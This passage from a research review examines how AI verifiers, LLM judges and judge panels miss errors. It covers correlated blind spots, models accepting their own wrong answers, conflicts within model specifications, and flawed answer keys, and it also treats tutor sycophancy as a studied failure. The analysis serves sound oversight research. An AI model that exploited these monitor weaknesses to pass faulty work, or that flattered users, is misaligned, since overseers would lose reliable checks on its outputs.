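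Each label also depends on just two people agreeing. If 60% of a country's speakers would object to a sentence, two speakers picked at random would both object only 36% of the time. Chance therefore largely determines which disputed sentences end up in the answer key. American annotators confirmed 64% of the errors that their fellow annotator had marked, while Bangladeshi annotators confirmed 87% of those in Bengali. Annotators accepted the models' marks more often, 84% to 93% of the time, perhaps because the models tended to mark errors that are easier to check.

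Local consensus is good evidence of what a detail means to people, but weaker evidence of how much a harm should count. If every landlord in a town agreed that the tenant's hardship didn't matter, the letter would still belittle it.

Flattery raises a different dispute, about what counts as sycophancy in a tutor. Kasneci and Kasneci discuss the objection that a tutor may be right to soften a correction because bluntness can discourage a student. A tutor may also have good reason to follow the conventions of the student's own teacher. They reply that they count a response as sycophantic only if it leaves the misconception uncorrected, however warm or cautious it is. This test works because the misconception is false however one thinks a tutor should behave, but it would be harder to apply to praise for a poem.

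When competent people disagree about whether something is an error, a verifier that doesn't flag it may have failed to detect the problem, or its judgment may match that of the people who wouldn't object. A single recall figure combines the two cases. Reporting recall separately for errors that almost everyone recognises would be more informative, as would testing whether the verifier can predict what share of readers would object.

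A model's verdict on a disputed case may not be stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models assigned blame differently when the same dilemma was told from another person's point of view, or when they were asked to give the verdict and the explanation in a different order. The changes were concentrated in borderline cases.

### Conflicts inside the written standard

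Writing the standard down helps only if verifiers interpret it the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%, and their overall agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.42). The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the principles and relatively few to models overlooking something.

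The principles can also conflict, in which case a judge could fail any reply by citing one of them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, built a tool called VeriSpec to find such conflicts. They divided the Model Spec into 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs, most of them about unrelated behaviour. Two rules conflict if both can apply in a situation where no reply satisfies both. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, which settles conflicts between levels, so only conflicts between rules of equal rank matter.

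VeriSpec sorts the rules into 32 groups by related behaviour. Claude Opus 5 then searches each group for conflicts. Each reported conflict must include a concrete situation, an argument that no reply would satisfy both rules, and an explanation of why nothing else in the document resolves the problem. Xie and colleagues ran this procedure five times and compared it with simpler methods using the same model. Two reviewers checked every reported conflict.

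| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document, given to an agent | 9 | 0 |
| One section at a time, arguments required | 10 | 1 |
| Groups of related rules, no arguments required | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 |

A strong model given the whole document found no real conflicts. It often flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. Checking the document section by section found only the conflict whose two rules were in the same section. VeriSpec did best, but most of its reports were still wrong, and its recall is unknown because nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains.

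In one confirmed conflict, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

In another example, a user describes putting her child at risk and asks the assistant to say that she isn't a bad mother. Xie and colleagues argue that one rule permits the polite reassurance while another forbids it as flattery. But the first rule makes following norms of politeness optional, so the assistant could withhold the reassurance without breaking either rule. By the paper's definition, this arguably isn't a conflict, although both the model and the human reviewers concluded that it was.

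## Do stronger models or several verifiers together miss less?

When a verifier misses a fault, a developer can replace it with a stronger model, switch to a model from another family (a line of related models, usually from one company), or combine several verifiers. A stronger model helps if the first one wasn't capable enough. The other two options help only if the verifiers miss different faults, and in many tests they mostly missed the same ones.

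### Solving the problem again

A model that checks an answer to a maths or science question often works out its own answer and compares the two. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, saw this habit when 15 models checked one another's answers to about 4,400 questions. Suppose a verifier did nothing else, and rejected every answer that differed from its own. Then

false-alarm rate = chance that its own answer is wrong when the answer it checks is right

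recall = 1 − chance that it makes the same mistake when the answer it checks is wrong

Such a verifier can reject a wrong answer to a problem it can't solve, as long as its own mistake is different. It accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake.

The results fit this picture fairly well. Verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. Another model read the wrongful rejections on hard problems and classified 39.1% of them as cases where the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

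Recall depended much more on which model had produced the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong maths answers but only 17% of the stronger Qwen3-32B's. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves in their written solutions, while stronger ones reason consistently from an early mistake. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of strength, because Qwen3-32B also belongs to the same model family as the verifier, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

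A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard questions in other subjects it hardly rose. When a strong model had written the answers, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a filter than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

These models are old, and current ones can solve many of the problems they failed on. But the models whose work needs checking have improved too, and their errors are harder to spot, so a better verifier may not miss fewer of them. Even at high effort, the Claude models that reviewed Django patches still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

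### Checking one's own work

If a verifier passes the errors it would have made, a model should be especially bad at checking its own answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much a verifier improves the answers that get through:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

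For example, suppose a model gets 60% of problems right, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 percentage points.

Among recent reasoning models, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked a relative's, and largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Similarity also mattered across families: the more alike two models' written solutions were, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted. (Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so "another family" here doesn't always mean another company.)

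This may be partly because strong reasoning models already check their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a finished answer are then ones the same model has already missed when checking.

Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths than for questions that depend on knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than producing one, whereas checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

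A model might accept its own errors because they are its own or because it accepts most answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations using six small open models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and for how readily the judges accepted each model's errors overall, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it was the judge's own. For a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting 78% to 93% of its own.

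Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Having it check one visible detail worked better. The model first picks a detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one, then looks for it without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. An early version of this check overturned 24% of the approvals of wrong answers, but also 12% of the approvals of correct ones. The full version accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best method that only hid the answer.

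Training can also help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after training on that task, and could also assess other models' solutions.

### What several verifiers should catch

Suppose several verifiers check the same output, and the system rejects it if any of them objects. If their misses are independent, the chances of missing multiply. With recalls r₁, r₂ and so on,

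combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Three verifiers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 0.8%. But if they all miss the same 20%, the second and third add nothing. Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose a share s of faults escapes every verifier for some common reason, and each verifier independently misses a share m of the rest. Then

combined recall = (1 − s) × (1 − mⁿ)

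which can't exceed 1 − s, however many verifiers the developer adds.

False alarms accumulate too. If one rejection is enough to fail a piece of work, three verifiers with independent false-alarm rates of 5% would wrongly reject 14% of correct work. A majority vote avoids this, but it can catch fewer faults than a single verifier. If three independent verifiers each catch 30% of faults, their majority catches only 22%, though it catches 90% if each catches 80%.

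Yang, He and Zhou ran three AI reviewers on agents' instruction files. The reviewers raised 3.9%, 3.2% and 1.3% of the concerns that people had raised, and together they raised 6.9%, or 132 of 1,912. The combined figure would have been 8.2% if their catches had been independent, and 8.5% if no two reviewers had raised the same concern. Removing the overlap would add only 30 catches and leave 1,750 misses, so the main problem here is that each reviewer catches so little. None of the three raised the other 93% of the concerns, although Yang, He and Zhou write that the tools miss largely different concerns.

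Overlap in what the tools catch reduces their combined recall more when the individual tools are better. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested four AI tools on ordinary code. A tool got credit if its comments led a coding agent to fix a problem that a human reviewer had found. The tools' recalls were 32.1%, 24.8%, 23.1% and 20.1%. Together they reached 41.5%, compared with the 69% expected if their misses were independent. The other three tools together caught only about 14% of what the best one, Claude Code, had missed, and using all four meant reading about 19 comments per proposed change instead of 7.

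Verifiers can share misses like these without sharing a blind spot. If some problems are harder to find, even verifiers that work quite differently will tend to miss the same ones. Either way, a second verifier's overall recall is a poor measure of its usefulness, and its recall on the faults the first one missed is a better one.

### Nine judges and two votes

For panels that vote, researchers often convert the overlap in errors into an effective number of votes:

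effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The result is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be as noisy as that of the k judges. It doesn't directly predict how often the majority is right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

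The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but identifying the best judge requires an answer key. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The three pairs with the most similar errors, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, each combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.46.

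Newer models are more accurate but seem to share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

A mixed panel of six strong and five weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second dataset, about safety, the strong models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding different models therefore seems to help only when they aren't much less accurate than the ones already on the panel.

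### Panels that solve the problem separately

Panels of models can do much better when each model solves the problem itself instead of judging an existing answer. Two judges that wrongly approve an answer give the same verdict, even if they made different mistakes. When models solve an open-answer maths problem themselves, those that get it right will agree, but those that make different mistakes will disagree because there are many possible wrong answers.

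In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 answers to each problem and compared several ways of choosing one. In the first, the model scored its own answers. In the second, Liu took the model's most common answer. In the third, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, and Liu used the panel's most common answer to make the choice.

| Benchmark | Model scores its own answers | Model's most common answer | Panel's most common answer | Best possible choice | Panel agrees on one wrong answer |
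|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

On AIME, the panel picked a right answer whenever Qwen3-235B had produced one, though the test had only 30 problems. Some of this gain may come from the panel's other models being stronger. They were probably better at these problems than Qwen3-235B, because the panel's majority was right 70% of the time when it answered them directly. Liu also compared panels of equal size and accuracy, and concluded that what matters is having models that make different mistakes.

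The last column shows the errors that agreement cannot expose. Liu describes their rate as near zero in maths, but it was higher on olympiad problems than on GPQA. Liu attributes the 14.3% on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format. That seems doubtful, because wrong answers should coincide more often on GPQA, which has only four options. The models also scored far below their usual level on both benchmarks, so a fault in the set-up may have inflated the figure.

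### Shared errors or a faulty answer key?

In rubric grading, a judge rates a text against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, so it might make different errors from a model that reasons first.

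The researchers took the Decider's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of human-rated texts and compared them with three LLM judges' ratings of the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as the Decider in 218 of 252 verdicts. About 121 would have matched if each judge had followed its usual pattern of answers for that criterion and correct rating. For Jev's most confident errors, 242 of 252 verdicts matched.

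More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated about 80% of the Decider's confident errors. Juries of judges were never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Unlike the instruction-file reviewers, these judges are often right individually, but when one is confidently wrong, a second rarely disagrees with it. Shared training may be one cause, since the Decider's training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the LLM judges.

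When several judges agree with one another but not with the answer key, though, the key may be wrong, or it may rest on rules the judges never received. The human raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges used criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote. If the raters followed a convention missing from those criteria, any careful reader could make the same "error". On essays by language learners, human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the LLM judges did so in at most 4%. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the Decider, in one of its settings, matched the raters about as well as they matched one another.

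The ratings were sometimes doubtful. Nearly half of the essay ratings fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. The Decider seemed to grade about half a level too harshly in its other setting, but rounding down would have removed the difference. Where several people had rated each item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items behind Jev's most confident errors.

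Selecting the most confident errors probably makes this worse, because a good judge will confidently give the correct answer where the answer key is wrong, and be marked wrong for it. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges still repeated its answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets.

A few wrong labels can make accurate judges look highly dependent. Suppose a share q of the labels is wrong at random, and each judge independently makes real mistakes on a share e of the items. If p is the error rate that the judges appear to have, then

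correlation between apparent errors = q × (1 − q) × (1 − 2e)² ÷ (p × (1 − p))

If 5% of labels are wrong and each judge makes real mistakes 3% of the time, each judge appears to be wrong 7.7% of the time, and the correlation between the judges' apparent errors is 0.59. Hossain and colleagues measured a slightly lower correlation, 0.56, for their three strong judges, which had similar apparent error rates. When they tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them, the correlation hardly changed, but they used much weaker judges for this test, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

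Nobody knows how many labels in that benchmark are wrong, though Kohli points out that some come from language models. Kohli's own data, which have 100 human labels per item, suggest that faulty labels aren't the full explanation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. For rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving untrained people the same criteria as the judges. If those people make the same errors, the criteria are probably badly worded.

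### Which errors gain from strength or variety

Stronger verifiers and combinations of verifiers both help most with catching reasoning errors, at least when the problem has a definite answer. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes of its own, and models that solve the problem separately can expose one another's mistakes when their answers differ. Using several different models helps less with proofs and code reviews, because there are no final answers to compare.

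Adding a different kind of verifier catches more contradictions of the evidence than adding another model. Ghafouri's six clinical judges together were barely better than the best one, but a rule checker combined with a majority of them stopped 97% of the faulty runs. The same is probably true for surface inconsistencies, since a program can compare two figures without being prone to the same errors as a language model.

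Voting does little to help verifiers catch omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, and none reliably separated notes with omissions from clean ones, even with a majority vote over repeated runs. Listing the facts and checking each one helped much more.

A second model could help catch a misread specification if it reads the text differently, because the disagreement would show that the text is ambiguous. But strong models tend to choose one reading without identifying the other, and if they all choose the same wrong one, a panel will approve the misreading unanimously. This would be fairly easy to test with the ambiguous mathematical statements that Feng, Mao and colleagues collected.

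With a wrong goal, neither strength nor variety can supply a purpose that is missing from every verifier's view.

How often different judges miss the same value errors is still unknown. The rubric results suggest that models from different companies can judge in the same ways. A judge that accounts for how Javanese readers react to jasmine would add more than several that don't, but a majority vote could still overrule it.
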